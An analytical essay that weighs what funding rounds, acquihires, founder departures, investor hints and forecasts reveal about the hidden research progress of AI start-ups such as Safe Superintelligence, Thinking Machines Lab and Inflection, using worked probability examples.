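Microsoft had a reason to play down Inflection, because regulators are more likely to clear a deal involving a weak competitor. Its internal documents are more convincing than its arguments, since staff wrote some of them before the deal. In these documents, staff regularly tracked other competitors but seldom mentioned Inflection. Microsoft had invested in Inflection and supplied it with cloud services, so it was better placed than most to notice a breakthrough there.

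The CMA concluded that Inflection did not have a strong capacity for innovation compared with its competitors. It examined the company's plans as well as its products, so a hidden lead is unlikely. But the CMA was assessing whether the deal would harm competition, and it didn't test the scientific value of unpublished research. It might have reached the same decision even if Inflection's researchers had a clever training method that was years away from affecting any market.

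### Valuable people and valuable results

One could argue that these deals proved the 2023 investors right. Microsoft put Suleyman in charge of a new division, Microsoft AI, and made Simonyan its chief scientist. Google described Shazeer to Reuters as "a preeminent researcher in machine learning", and Fortune (2026) reports that he went on to co-lead its flagship Gemini models. Companies that already have excellent researchers don't spend billions on people they consider ordinary. Two competitors also told the CMA that Inflection's main strengths were its engineers and managers.

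Google's payment was credible evidence of Shazeer's ability, because it was so large and Google had worked with him for years. But, like Alphabet's later investment in Discovery Loop, it reveals much less about what he had found since leaving the company. Google would have had good reason to want him back even if Character.AI's latest models were merely decent.

The licences could be evidence that the technology was valuable too. In a memo to staff that GeekWire published, the Amazon executive Rohit Prasad wrote that Adept's technology would "accelerate our roadmap" for building agents. But Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted its licence so that the former Inflection employees could use what they knew without being sued. All three licences were non-exclusive, so competitors could license the same technology, which is surprising if the buyers thought they were getting a decisive advantage.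 The non-exclusive terms aren't conclusive, though, because an exclusive licence might have attracted more attention from regulators.

Hiring a lab's researchers also brings in some of its results, because people who have trained several large models know which methods failed and which settings work, and much of that is unpublished. The CMA thought that Microsoft gained more from hiring an established team than it could have gained by recruiting the same number of people separately. It also noted that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing it. The deals therefore suggest that the three labs had built up useful know-how. This counts as internal progress, but it is modest, and any competent lab would have some of it.

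Adept's explanation concerned funding rather than a technical breakthrough or failure. It said that continuing to build general-purpose models as well as a product would have required "significant attention on fundraising". *Amazon Onboards Adept* describes the cost of Adept's models as unsustainable without new investment. The company had raised more than $410 million, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). Even funding that seems to show investors' confidence in a lab may pay for only a year or two of research.

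### The three companies in 2026

Inflection spent the year after the deal selling AI to businesses. Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) describes this as a shift away from chasing superintelligence. Inflection has since returned to its original market. Renascence's *Inflection AI relaunches with Pi Journeys after Microsoft exit* (2026) reports that Inflection launched a new companion product in August.

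Character.AI still runs its chatbots, now on open models from Meta, DeepSeek and others, according to Sacra. After lawsuits accusing it of endangering children, it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the cases in January 2026. Adept kept about 20 employees after the Amazon deal and has attracted little public attention since.

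## Safe Superintelligence: $32 billion with nothing published

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had not released a model, a product or a paper by 25 November 2026, according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had all shown the public a product or a prototype by the time of their large funding rounds. Sutskever founded SSI in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. It has about 50 employees and offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

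SSI's founders planned for it to work without publishing. They described it as a lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning safe AI that is far more capable than people, and they intended to skip the usual product cycles. When a lab that normally publishes stops, outsiders can ask what changed. But SSI would probably have stayed quiet whether its research went well or badly, so its silence is barely evidence of either, and outsiders have to look at its funding rounds instead.

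| Date | Age of SSI | Amount raised | Valuation | Main investors named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 3 months | $1 billion | $5 billion | Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, DST Global |
| April 2025 | 10 months | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks |
| July 2026 | 25 months | About $5 billion (reported, not disclosed) | Not disclosed | Nvidia |

### From $5 billion to $32 billion

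The first round can't have reflected much research done at SSI, because three months is barely enough time to hire a team and rent computers. Sutskever may have brought an idea with him, and investors may have heard more about it than the public did, but at best they were judging a proposal. He told Reuters that year that SSI had "a new mountain to climb" and gave few other details.

The valuation then rose sixfold, reaching $32 billion by April 2025. On 7 February, according to Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion*, SSI was discussing a round at a valuation of at least $20 billion. Eleven days later, Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the figure was over $30 billion and that the venture firm Greenoaks would lead the round with $500 million.

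Neither article mentions a demonstration, test score or early result. Reuters attributed investors' interest to Sutskever's reputation and the novel approach he had said his team was working on. Investors may have seen more privately, but the 2026 announcement of the Nvidia deal described Nvidia's access to the research as "rare", which suggests that most earlier investors had less access.

If both February reports were accurate, SSI's valuation rose by about half in eleven days. SSI could have discovered something in that time, but investors bidding against each other is a more likely cause. Reuters' figure was a minimum, so the real increase may have been smaller.

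AI valuations were rising generally. OpenAI, valued at $157 billion in October 2024, was in talks to double that to $300 billion. If the general rise had also doubled SSI's valuation to $10 billion, a further threefold rise would still need explaining.

Sutskever's earlier work may account for much of the rest. At OpenAI, he had founded the team whose research led to the company's reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of them, o1, in the same month as SSI's first round, and other labs soon adopted the approach. So by February 2025, investors had new public evidence that his last big idea had worked, and they could reasonably have paid much more for his next one even if SSI had no results.

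The rise in SSI's valuation from $5 billion to $32 billion could also reflect only a small change in what investors believed. If success would make SSI worth $1 trillion, the break-even chance of success rose from 0.5% to 3.2%, so investors could have paid the higher price while still almost certain that SSI would fail.

SSI's valuation is also somewhat more impressive because the market had just had a scare. In January the Chinese start-up DeepSeek unveiled a cheap model that rivalled the best American ones, and Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion. Reuters treated SSI's fundraising as a test of whether famous AI start-ups could still raise money at such high valuations. But DeepSeek may also have helped SSI by making it seem more plausible that a small team with good ideas could compete with much bigger spenders.

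In April, Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported that two strategic investors had joined SSI's backers, on terms Reuters could not determine. Alphabet's cloud business announced the same week that it would sell SSI large numbers of tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs. Two sources said SSI was mainly using TPUs for its research. Alphabet therefore knew something about how much computing SSI wanted, which indicates SSI's ambitions but not its results.

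### Meta's offer and Gross's departure

According to FutureSearch's timeline, Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI outright in June 2025, and SSI refused. Gross then left for Meta's new superintelligence lab. He had been SSI's chief executive (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). Sutskever replaced him, and Levy became president.

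The offer reveals little about SSI's research. Meta was building a new lab and wanted well-known people. There is no public sign that it had examined SSI's work before it approached the company. It could have wanted Sutskever for the same reason Google wanted Shazeer back.

The refusal is more informative, because the founders gave something up by making it. If SSI's research had been failing, an offer from Meta would have been an excellent way out. Sutskever turned it down, so he probably still believed in the research. But money may have mattered less to him than to most founders, since he owned $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares in 2023. He had also set up SSI to avoid commercial pressure, and someone with that aim might refuse to sell to Meta even if he thought the research was unlikely to succeed.

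Gross's departure is evidence against a breakthrough. As chief executive, he presumably knew how the research was going, and he had more to gain than almost anyone if it was going very well, yet he left for Meta, a competitor. However, he may have preferred Meta's offer or the job there. He also had less of a research background than Sutskever or Levy, and Levy stayed.

Suppose that 90% of labs with a breakthrough would refuse such an offer, compared with 50% of labs without one. Suppose also that 10% of labs with a breakthrough would lose their chief executive soon afterwards, compared with 20% of the others. With these invented figures, the likelihood ratios are 1.8 for the refusal and 0.5 for the departure. Their product is 0.9, so an outsider who counted both would barely change their estimate of whether the lab had a breakthrough.

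An outsider would have become more optimistic about SSI after hearing only about the refused offer, and less optimistic after hearing only about Gross's departure. The two events are also connected, because a company that fails to buy a lab can still try to hire its leaders. This makes a departure more likely regardless of how the research is going.

### What Sutskever said in November 2025

Sutskever gave the fullest public account of his thinking in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, apparently in November 2025. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, gives that date, and FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) also places his remarks on gradual release in late 2025. FutureSearch's separate timeline appears to be mistaken in putting the interview in July 2026, just before the rumours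 of a launch. The date matters because a change of plan announced in July 2026 would have looked like preparation for a product.

He divided recent AI history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, when labs improved their models mainly by adding data and computing power. He thought more scaling would still help but that the field needed new ideas again. Web Directions' *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* summarises his main complaint, that models do very well on tests but have had much less effect on the economy. He blamed this partly on poor generalisation, meaning models are much worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations.

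His idea of superintelligence was a system that learns as it works, an ability researchers call continual learning. He compared it to a very bright 15-year-old who is not yet a doctor or a programmer but can become either with practice.

Sutskever also softened his position that SSI would release nothing until it had built superintelligence. He said that even a "straight shot" would involve releasing superintelligence gradually. He also said SSI might release something earlier, because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because people might need experience with powerful AI to prepare for it, while its developers learned how safe it was in practice.

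None of this required SSI to have a research result. A stuck lab could want a product for the first reason, and a lab close to superintelligence could want to release it gradually for the second. But outsiders did learn from the interview which problem SSI was probably working on, and that became important in August 2026.

### Nvidia's look inside

On 27 July 2026, Nvidia and SSI announced the investment that followed Nvidia's "rare access". SSI would get Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems and increase its computing power tenfold. In a post that Dina quotes, SSI said the increase would happen within 12 months.

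Neither company disclosed how much Nvidia invested, though their announcement calls the investment "substantial". SiliconANGLE cites a Bloomberg report of "multiple billions of dollars", while 机器之心 cites Reuters for a figure of about $5 billion. FutureSearch adds that $5 billion to the earlier $1 billion and $2 billion for a total of about $8 billion. SiliconANGLE gives a total of more than $7 billion, based on data from the research firm PitchBook. FutureSearch also found company profiles with totals ranging from $3 billion to a "fabricated" $14.1 billion. If the reported $5 billion is right, $8 billion is the best of these totals, but SSI has not confirmed it.

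The companies also didn't give a valuation. The $32 billion figure in news reports about the deal dates from April 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia paid a higher or lower price per share than Greenoaks did.

The strongest evidence in SSI's favour may be that it was willing to let Nvidia see its research. SSI had twice raised money largely on Sutskever's name and could probably have tried to do so again. Showing Nvidia the research carried two risks: Nvidia supplies and invests in SSI's rivals, and if the results were poor, an important investor would find out. A lab with good results has much less reason to worry about the second risk.

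Nvidia was also a better judge of SSI's research than most investors. It employs people who train large models, and it had been a shareholder for more than a year. If the research had disappointed its staff, Nvidia could have kept its existing stake and sold chips to SSI without investing billions more.

But Nvidia had good commercial reasons to invest. SSI had mainly used Google's chips, so the deal helped Nvidia win a prominent lab from a competitor. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that Nvidia would probably get its money back through chip purchases. Nvidia also got SSI's help designing future computing platforms and a public endorsement from Sutskever, who called the deal "our big bet on the Vera Rubin platform". Nvidia already owned part of SSI, so it would benefit if the announcement made other investors more optimistic.

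It is also unclear what Nvidia saw. The announcement doesn't reveal who examined the research, for how long, or whether they chose the tests.

The companies claimed less than some reports said they did. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, praised Sutskever's past breakthroughs and said he was excited to see what new ones SSI "will discover". He didn't mention any breakthroughs SSI had already made, although he may have been keeping SSI's work confidential. SiliconANGLE wrote that Nvidia had credited SSI with several significant research milestones, but Nvidia's press release contains no such claim.

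Even SSI claimed only, in a post, that "we reached the point where our research is worth scaling." The research had presumably worked on small models, and SSI was about to pay to find out whether it also works on large ones.

The post also implies that SSI had reached this point only recently. If so, investors valued it at $32 billion more than a year before it had anything worth scaling.

As a rough illustration, suppose that before the deal an outsider saw a 40% chance that SSI had a method that worked well on small models. Suppose also that there was an 80% chance Nvidia would invest if it saw such a method, and a 40% chance it would invest for the commercial benefits if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the outsider's estimate should rise to about 57%. If one in five such methods still works on much larger models, the chance that SSI has one that does rises only from 8% to about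 11%.

A higher ratio makes sense if Nvidia would rarely have invested without being impressed. A ratio of 8 raises the first estimate to about 84% and the second to about 17%.

### How the August rumour grew

A few days after the deal, people began to expect a product. In early August Gavin Baker, founder of the investment firm Atreides, said on the podcast Invest Like the Best that SSI would release its first model that month. Globes lists Atreides among SSI's investors, so he may have heard this from the company. The remark seems to have been a small part of a long conversation, since the episode description is mostly about markets and chips and doesn't mention SSI.

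On 25 August Casado, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz had backed SSI since 2024, posted that he had just got access to a new model. He predicted it would be one of the year's most important releases, perhaps the most important. He didn't name the model or the lab, and it remains unclear which he meant.

On the same day, the AI commentator Andrew Curran said he had heard that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. He warned that the rumour was unverified and that he knew little about the model.

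机器之心 connected the three remarks the next morning. Baker had said that SSI was about to release a model, Casado's firm was an SSI investor, and Sutskever had talked about continual learning. The publication concluded that the clues pointed to SSI but acknowledged that Casado had shared no test results and nobody had confirmed the breakthrough.

Globes went further that evening, citing unnamed experts who said SSI seemed to have solved several problems that limited even the best models. Today's models learn during training, when a computer adjusts their weights, the numbers that determine how they respond. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. A model can use a document that a user gives it, but only within that conversation. According to Globes, SSI's model could apparently update its weights while reading.

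This would be a major advance, because changing a model's weights to store something new can damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Very cautious updates avoid it but teach the model little. Larger updates can also weaken the effects of its safety training. Globes reported estimates that SSI had solved this too, but gave no test results to support them.

It also quoted a University of Toronto researcher who had apparently tried a model from an unnamed, secretive company and wrote that it knew everything he had written in the past 15 years. He may have been joking. Even if he wasn't, an ordinary model could have learned a good deal about him from the published papers and web pages it was trained on.

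The story could seem convincing without any of these people identifying SSI's model, because each remark filled a gap in another. Baker gave the company and the date, Casado expressed excitement, and Curran mentioned a technical breakthrough. But Casado may have been excited about another company's model, since his firm also backs Thinking Machines Lab and World Labs, and investors can get early access to models from companies they haven't invested in.

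The reference to continual learning didn't single out SSI either, because other start-ups are working on it too. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin describe their start-up Engram, which aims to build a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded another start-up, Oak Lab. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

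Sutskever had discussed continual learning in public nine months earlier, so anyone inventing or guessing at an SSI breakthrough would have chosen it. The match with his interview therefore made the rumour more believable but not much more likely to be true.

Suppose each of these is 60% likely to be true: Casado meant SSI's model, Curran's unnamed lab was SSI, and the breakthrough was real. If the three were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be about 22%. They are not fully independent, but all three together are still less likely than any one alone.

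August ended without a release. SSI may have postponed a launch or, as Globes suggested, let some people test a model privately. Baker may also have misunderstood what he heard. The missing launch counts against his claim about timing but shows little about SSI's research, because a lab can postpone a good model for safety testing or a bad one for more work.

### Why investors' hints are weak evidence

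Baker and Casado were both in a position to know more about SSI than the public. But investors benefit from excitement about the companies they own, and Globes reported that some of SSI's backers were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. An investor who wanted a launch might have repeated an optimistic date too readily.

Nvidia would lose billions if SSI failed. Baker and Casado risked only some credibility and perhaps SSI's trust by talking. Baker at least made a prediction that people could check, but Casado's post was so vague that almost any successful model released in the following months could prove it right.

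He also seems to doubt that investors can judge the most expensive models by trying them. In *知名风投a16z：过去75年的“创新方法论”，AI已经彻底改写*, 龙 summarises a podcast in which Casado discussed a model that had cost $20 billion to build. He didn't think he and a colleague would understand what it could do even after testing it. He was talking about the limits of future AI, not about SSI. Still, he wrote his August post just after getting access to the new model, when he could hardly have tested it thoroughly.

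A useful hint would have included the name of the lab, what the model did, and how it compared with others on a test someone else had chosen. Even an anonymous leak can contain some of this detail, as the Q* report did.

### Forecasts and disagreements

In August, FutureSearch put the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026, including a model, a paper or a public demonstration, at 38%. The estimate had fallen to 5% by 14 November and fell to 3% after another update that month. The forecasters gave SSI's long silence as the main reason, along with the time it would take to train a model on the new chips.

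A simple calculation gives some idea of how much the August news had influenced them. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. After *n* months without a release, the chance of at least one in the next *k* months is

*k* / (*n* + *k* + 1)

In mid-August, after 26 months of silence from SSI and with about four and a half months of the year left, the rule gives a chance of about 14%. FutureSearch's forecast was much higher, at 38%, presumably because of the Nvidia deal and Baker's remark. Moving from 14% to 38% takes a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. In late November, after 29 months of silence and with a little over one month left, the rule gives about 4%, so FutureSearch's 3% was close to what SSI's silence alone would suggest.

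The rule treats every month alike, which is unrealistic for a lab that has just bought far more computing power. FutureSearch expects the added computing power to make a release more likely in 2027, but it still gives a 40% chance that SSI will show the public nothing through 2028. It gives a 30% chance that SSI's first release by then will be a research publication or demonstration, a 24% chance that it will be a model that people or developers can use online, and a 6% chance that it will be a consumer or business product.

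These are forecasts of publication, and FutureSearch is much more optimistic about SSI's technical prospects. It considers SSI the most credible challenger to the leading labs among the neolabs, AI start-ups that are founded by researchers from those labs and raise large sums, often before they have a product. It expects SSI to have a model as good as the leading labs' around June 2030, possibly without having shown the public anything. Since SSI has published no results, forecasters have to base this forecast largely on its founders, funding and computing power. Citing it as separate evidence of progress would count those facts twice.

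Online commenters disagreed about what SSI would do after the Nvidia announcement. One thought it might release a product after all, since it had already shared research with Nvidia. Another expected it to say nothing until it had superintelligence. That commenter thought neither of Sutskever's reasons for an earlier release still applied. The leading labs seemed confident that they were within five years of human-level AI, so SSI wouldn't have long to wait, and existing models were already getting people used to powerful AI.

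That argument depends on the other labs' confidence being a good guide to SSI's schedule, and it may not be. SSI is following a different approach with much less computing power, so its researchers could expect to need longer even if the other labs were right about their own schedules.

A third commenter predicted that SSI would release an "underwhelming product" to stay relevant. Someone replied that this could backfire. People who follow SSI can now think that it will probably produce nothing useful but might produce something extraordinary, and a weak model would make the extraordinary outcome seem much less likely. On this argument, a lab with disappointing results has a good reason to stay silent, as does a lab that wants to protect excellent results.

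On the public evidence, another participant was too harsh in thinking that Sutskever would be guilty of fraud if SSI turned out not to have a vastly more efficient kind of model. He has said that the research is worth scaling, which could be true even if the method later fails. Investors who fund an uncertain experiment have not been cheated just because it doesn't work.

SSI can probably continue for some time without showing how much progress it has made. It has already taken a large investment from Nvidia without disclosing the valuation, and it could do so again. FutureSearch's median forecast for SSI's most recently reported valuation as of the end of 2027 is $35 billion, with an 80% range of $30 billion to $100 billion. Much of the probability is at exactly $32 billion, because the forecasters think another valuation may never become public.

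## Thinking Machines Lab: a large seed round and departing founders

Thinking Machines Lab raised its first $2 billion without a product, much as SSI did, but it has since released several models. Outsiders can therefore compare what they inferred from its funding and staffing with what it later released.

Murati launched the company in February 2025, five months after she announced she was leaving OpenAI. Zoph, who had resigned the same day, became chief technology officer, and Schulman became chief scientist after a short time at Anthropic. Luke Metz and Andrew Tulloch were also co-founders. TechCrunch's *Mira Murati’s startup, Thinking Machines Lab, is losing two of its co-founders* describes the company's team as high-profile, with researchers from OpenAI, Meta and the French lab Mistral AI.

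In July 2025 the company raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) calls this the largest seed round in Silicon Valley history. Wikipedia's *Thinking Machines Lab* lists Andreessen Horowitz as the lead investor, with Nvidia and its competitor AMD among the others. It also puts the staff at about 50 that year, so the valuation was roughly $240 million per employee.

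Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that the company had released no model or product by then. Six months later, in January 2026, Kahn and Goldman could list only some papers and blog posts about training methods and a service called Tinker, which had opened to a limited group in October. Tinker lets developers fine-tune open models, which means training them further on examples of a particular task.

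The investors could judge the lab by the founders' careers and whatever the founders chose to show them from about five months of work. The founders had even less evidence when they joined, because the lab had not yet done any research.

### Six departures in four months

Tulloch left in October 2025 for Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the company. The American Bazaar quotes a spokesperson who said Tulloch was leaving "for personal reasons" and called his work "foundational".

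The larger loss came on 14 January 2026. Murati told a staff meeting that she had fired Zoph. During the meeting, Metz and Sam Schoenholz announced on the company's Slack that they were quitting, according to The Information. OpenAI said the same day that it had hired all three.

| Person | Role at Thinking Machines | Left or reported leaving | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Co-founder | October 2025 | Meta |
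| Barret Zoph | Co-founder, chief technology officer | 14 January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Luke Metz | Co-founder | 14 January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Sam Schoenholz | Founding team | 14 January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Lia Guy | Researcher | 15 January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Ian O'Connell | Researcher | 15 January 2026 | Not reported |

The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati reportedly told staff that she had fired him for "unethical conduct", while The Information's source said her reasons were poor performance and talking to competitors. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said the hires had been "in the works for several weeks". She told her staff that Zoph had informed Murati on Monday that he was thinking of leaving, that Murati had fired him on Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns.

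The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague* relays a Wall Street Journal report of a tense meeting two days before Zoph was fired. Zoph and two others asked for Zoph to have more say in decisions, and Murati asked why he had not been doing his job. The Journal also reported that Zoph's relationship with a junior colleague, who did not report to him, had earlier caused friction with Murati. Zoph said the company fired him only after it learned he was leaving. He said it was "false and defamatory" to suggest that the company had cited poor performance or unethical conduct to him.

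A source in *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* claimed that Murati acted before she knew Zoph was going to OpenAI. That is hard to reconcile with Zoph's account, although she may have known that he was talking to competitors but not that he had chosen one.

Zoph's exit may reflect his view of the company's prospects if he decided to leave before Murati decided to dismiss him, but if she decided first, it mainly reflects her view of him. Metz and Schoenholz seem to have left by choice, so their exits are easier to interpret.

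### Why leaving can reveal more than joining

A founder who leaves a lab has seen its confidential research, including the failed experiments, while a recruit usually has to decide whether to join before seeing it. Leaving also tends to cost a founder money. Start-up shares normally vest, meaning the holder earns them gradually, often over four years with none in the first year, and someone who leaves early gives up the rest. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left eleven months after the company's launch, so on those terms, counted from the launch, they would have lost all their shares. Their actual terms are not public, and founders often negotiate better ones.

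The size of the sacrifice determines how much an outsider can learn. Suppose a founder's unvested shares would be worth $1 billion if the lab succeeded and nothing if it failed, and a competitor offers extra pay to someone who will leave. A founder who cares only about the average payoff should leave if

chance of success × $1 billion < extra pay

If the competitor offers $50 million, only a founder who thinks the lab has less than a 5% chance of success will accept, so a departure would be a very bad sign about the research. If the competitor offers $400 million, a founder who gives the lab a 39% chance will accept too, and that would be a very optimistic estimate for a company less than a year old. A founder who prefers certain money to a gamble might leave with an even higher estimate.

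Outsiders rarely know the size of the offer, so they can't tell which of these situations applies. By the same reasoning, staying is informative when the competing offers are large. Schulman remained at Thinking Machines after the January departures, but nobody outside knows what competitors offered him, if anything.

### Other reasons to go

Money was probably a major reason people left. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the lab's staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were mostly about pay and that people "are being offered insane packages to return to OpenAI". Meta had reportedly offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. Shares in the larger companies were also easier to sell, since Google and Meta were already publicly traded and OpenAI and Anthropic had talked about going public within a year or two.

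The same researcher suggested that Simo saw a chance to disrupt Thinking Machines' fundraising. The company had been discussing a new round at a $50 billion valuation since late 2025, and venture capitalists dislike seeing founders leave. If that was OpenAI's motive, the fundraising would have made departures more likely, regardless of how the lab's research was going. It would also mean that OpenAI took the lab seriously as a competitor, which is a mildly encouraging sign for the lab's prospects.

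Some staff disagreed with the company about what it should build. WIRED's *Thinking Machines Cofounder's Office Relationship Preceded His Termination* reports that the conflict between Murati and Zoph did not fully explain the other departures, and cites WIRED's earlier reporting on this disagreement. Kahn and Goldman's source also described frustration about product plans but thought the company had recently dealt with it. Kahn and Goldman noted that Zoph would report to Simo instead of OpenAI's head of research, and that Metz and Schoenholz would report to Zoph. The three may have wanted to work on products, which would make their move poor evidence of the quality of Thinking Machines' research.

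A shortage of computing power could even drive people away from good research. Kahn and Goldman suggest that the newer labs may struggle to get enough chips. A researcher whose idea works on a small model needs many chips to find out whether it scales, and may go back to a company that has them.

Colleagues also follow one another, so their exits may not be independent evidence. Suppose an outsider starts with a 20% estimate that the lab has made a breakthrough, and thinks a founder is half as likely to resign if it has as if it hasn't. Treating the three exits to OpenAI on 14 January as independent would cut the estimate to 3%. But OpenAI hired the three together and had two of them report to the third. If they made a single decision, the estimate should fall only to about 11%, and if Murati's dismissal of Zoph set off the other exits, it should fall even less.

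### Employee turnover and share prices

*Information dispersion across employees and stock returns* (Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu, 2021) found that listed companies that lost more staff than they gained later had worse share returns than investors should have expected.

In the 2020 draft, Agrawal and colleagues used the LinkedIn job histories of just over a million people who had worked between 1985 and 2016 at companies in the Russell 1000, an index of large American firms. For each company and month, they calculated the rate of net departures, which is departures minus arrivals, divided by the number of employees. They then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in the quarter of companies with the lowest rates and betting against the quarter with the highest.

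This strategy earned about 0.42% a month, or 5% a year, more than the shares' exposure to standard market risks would explain. Some details seem to support applying the finding to AI labs. Job moves by engineers and middle managers predicted returns, while moves by finance and administrative staff did not. The effect was also much larger, at about 1.1% a month, in the first three years after a company listed on the stock market, when investors know less about it.

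The evidence that departures are more informative than arrivals is weaker than the theory suggests. Agrawal and colleagues repeated the test separately for departures and arrivals, in eight versions each. Departures predicted returns in four versions and arrivals in three. Arrivals did better than departures over the full period when larger companies were given more weight.

One reason may be that recruits know more than the simple argument assumes. The researchers also surveyed people from their sample. Those who had joined a company rated the importance of information from its current or former employees at 3.9 out of 5, about the same as public information. People who had left rated the importance of their employer's prospects at 4.4 and their personal circumstances at 3.6. Only 16% of those contacted replied, and people may be more comfortable blaming a former employer's prospects than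 a private difficulty.

Other work supports parts of the finding. *Employee turnover and firm performance* (2022) found that the link between higher turnover and worse later performance disappears when turnover is very low, so losing a few people may do no harm. It also found that performance was more uncertain when turnover was higher. *Information of employee decisions and stock returns in the Korean stock market* (2023) avoided LinkedIn data because LinkedIn users are not a random sample of workers and can make mistakes in their job histories.

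### From a million workers to a handful of founders

A 5% annual gain is large for an investor who can spread money over hundreds of companies, but it is little help in judging any one of them. As a rough illustration, suppose a typical share's monthly return has a standard deviation of 10%, and that shares move independently. A company from the quarter of companies that lost the fewest staff would then have a higher return than one from the quarter that lost the most in only about 51% of months.

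Averaging makes the signal visible. Agrawal and colleagues recorded no departures in more than half of the company-months in their sample, and many of those they did record must have been due to illness, family moves or quarrels with a manager. Such reasons largely cancel out across a thousand companies and 32 years, but at Thinking Machines, one quarrel may account for three of the six departures.

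The employees in the study also seem to have known about rising costs rather than research breakthroughs, since high net departures predicted higher operating costs but had no clear relationship with revenue. An engineer can see that a project is running over budget long before an investor can, but it is much harder for anyone, including a founder, to know whether an unfinished training method will work.

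A departure can also damage a small company directly. Agrawal and colleagues argued against this explanation for their own results, partly because the effect was slightly stronger where replacement workers should have been easier to find. But a company with thousands of engineers can replace one more easily than a lab with 50 people can replace its chief technology officer. If the lab loses that person during a funding round, its prospects may get worse even if its research is excellent. Someone who later saw the lab struggle could easily conclude that the founders had known it was failing, when their exit had helped cause the failure.

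### What the lab released

In January the commentator Siegler guessed that Thinking Machines would either announce new funding soon, to counter the bad news, or lose its whole team to a larger company. Neither had happened by the summer. Soumith Chintala, already a senior member of the team, replaced Zoph. In March the company agreed a deal for Nvidia computing hardware that will use a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

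In May, Thinking Machines previewed a model for live conversation that listens and speaks at the same time. According to *Thinking Machines drops a new, highly responsive model designed for humanlike interactions*, the company claimed that the model responded less than 0.4 seconds after a speaker finished, compared with 0.57 seconds for a Google model and 1.18 seconds for an OpenAI model. If those figures are right, a lab that had lost three of its founders was ahead of two much larger competitors on at least one measure.

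Its first general-purpose model, Inkling, followed on 15 July with open weights, so anyone can download and adapt it. The company said it was "not the strongest model available today, closed or open" and presented it as a good base for customers to fine-tune. The Decoder ranked it ahead of other American open models but behind Chinese ones.

The $12 billion valuation was probably not a sign of a secret breakthrough. The company trained Inkling partly on data from other labs' open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot. A lab with a much stronger model of its own would have had little reason to do that. Thinking Machines could still have had a better training method that it had not yet used at full scale, and Axios reports that more powerful successors were already in training.

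But the January exits were a misleading signal too, because the research was not failing. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Inkling a score of 41 and Inkling Small 40. Inkling Small has less than a third as many parameters (weights), and no open model of its size or below scored higher. Getting nearly the same performance from a much smaller model takes technical skill.

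Inkling Small has 276 billion parameters, the same number as the conversation model from May. The lab may therefore have built both models from the same base and had a version of that base for at least two months before it announced Inkling Small. That would be a modest example of internal progress that didn't show up in news about the lab's funding or staff.

The people who left in January may not have known how Inkling would turn out either. The Next Web's *Thinking Machines debuts Inkling, a giant open model* (2026) describes the Nvidia systems used for the model as part of the March deal. If the main training run began only in March, those who left had seen at most the earlier, smaller experiments.

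### A lower price for a lab with more to show

The funding talks at a $50 billion valuation stalled. The departures may have put investors off, or that valuation may have been too high for a company whose only product was still in limited testing.

By September 2026 the company was again in talks to raise money. The first reports, which many outlets repeated, put the amount at $1 billion or more. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, notes that The Information had since raised its figure to between $5 billion and $6 billion, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. The venture firm Accel would lead the round. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had described the talks to its own investors. This was better evidence than an ordinary rumour, because a firm that misleads its investors risks losing them. However, the earlier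 talks had also been real and had ended without a deal.

The $40 billion figure is more than three times the July 2025 valuation, but a fifth below the one the company discussed before it had released any model. Someone who measured progress by valuation would have concluded that the lab went backwards during the months when it produced nearly everything it is known for. The two figures come from negotiations and may not be strictly comparable, but the valuation does not appear to have followed the research.

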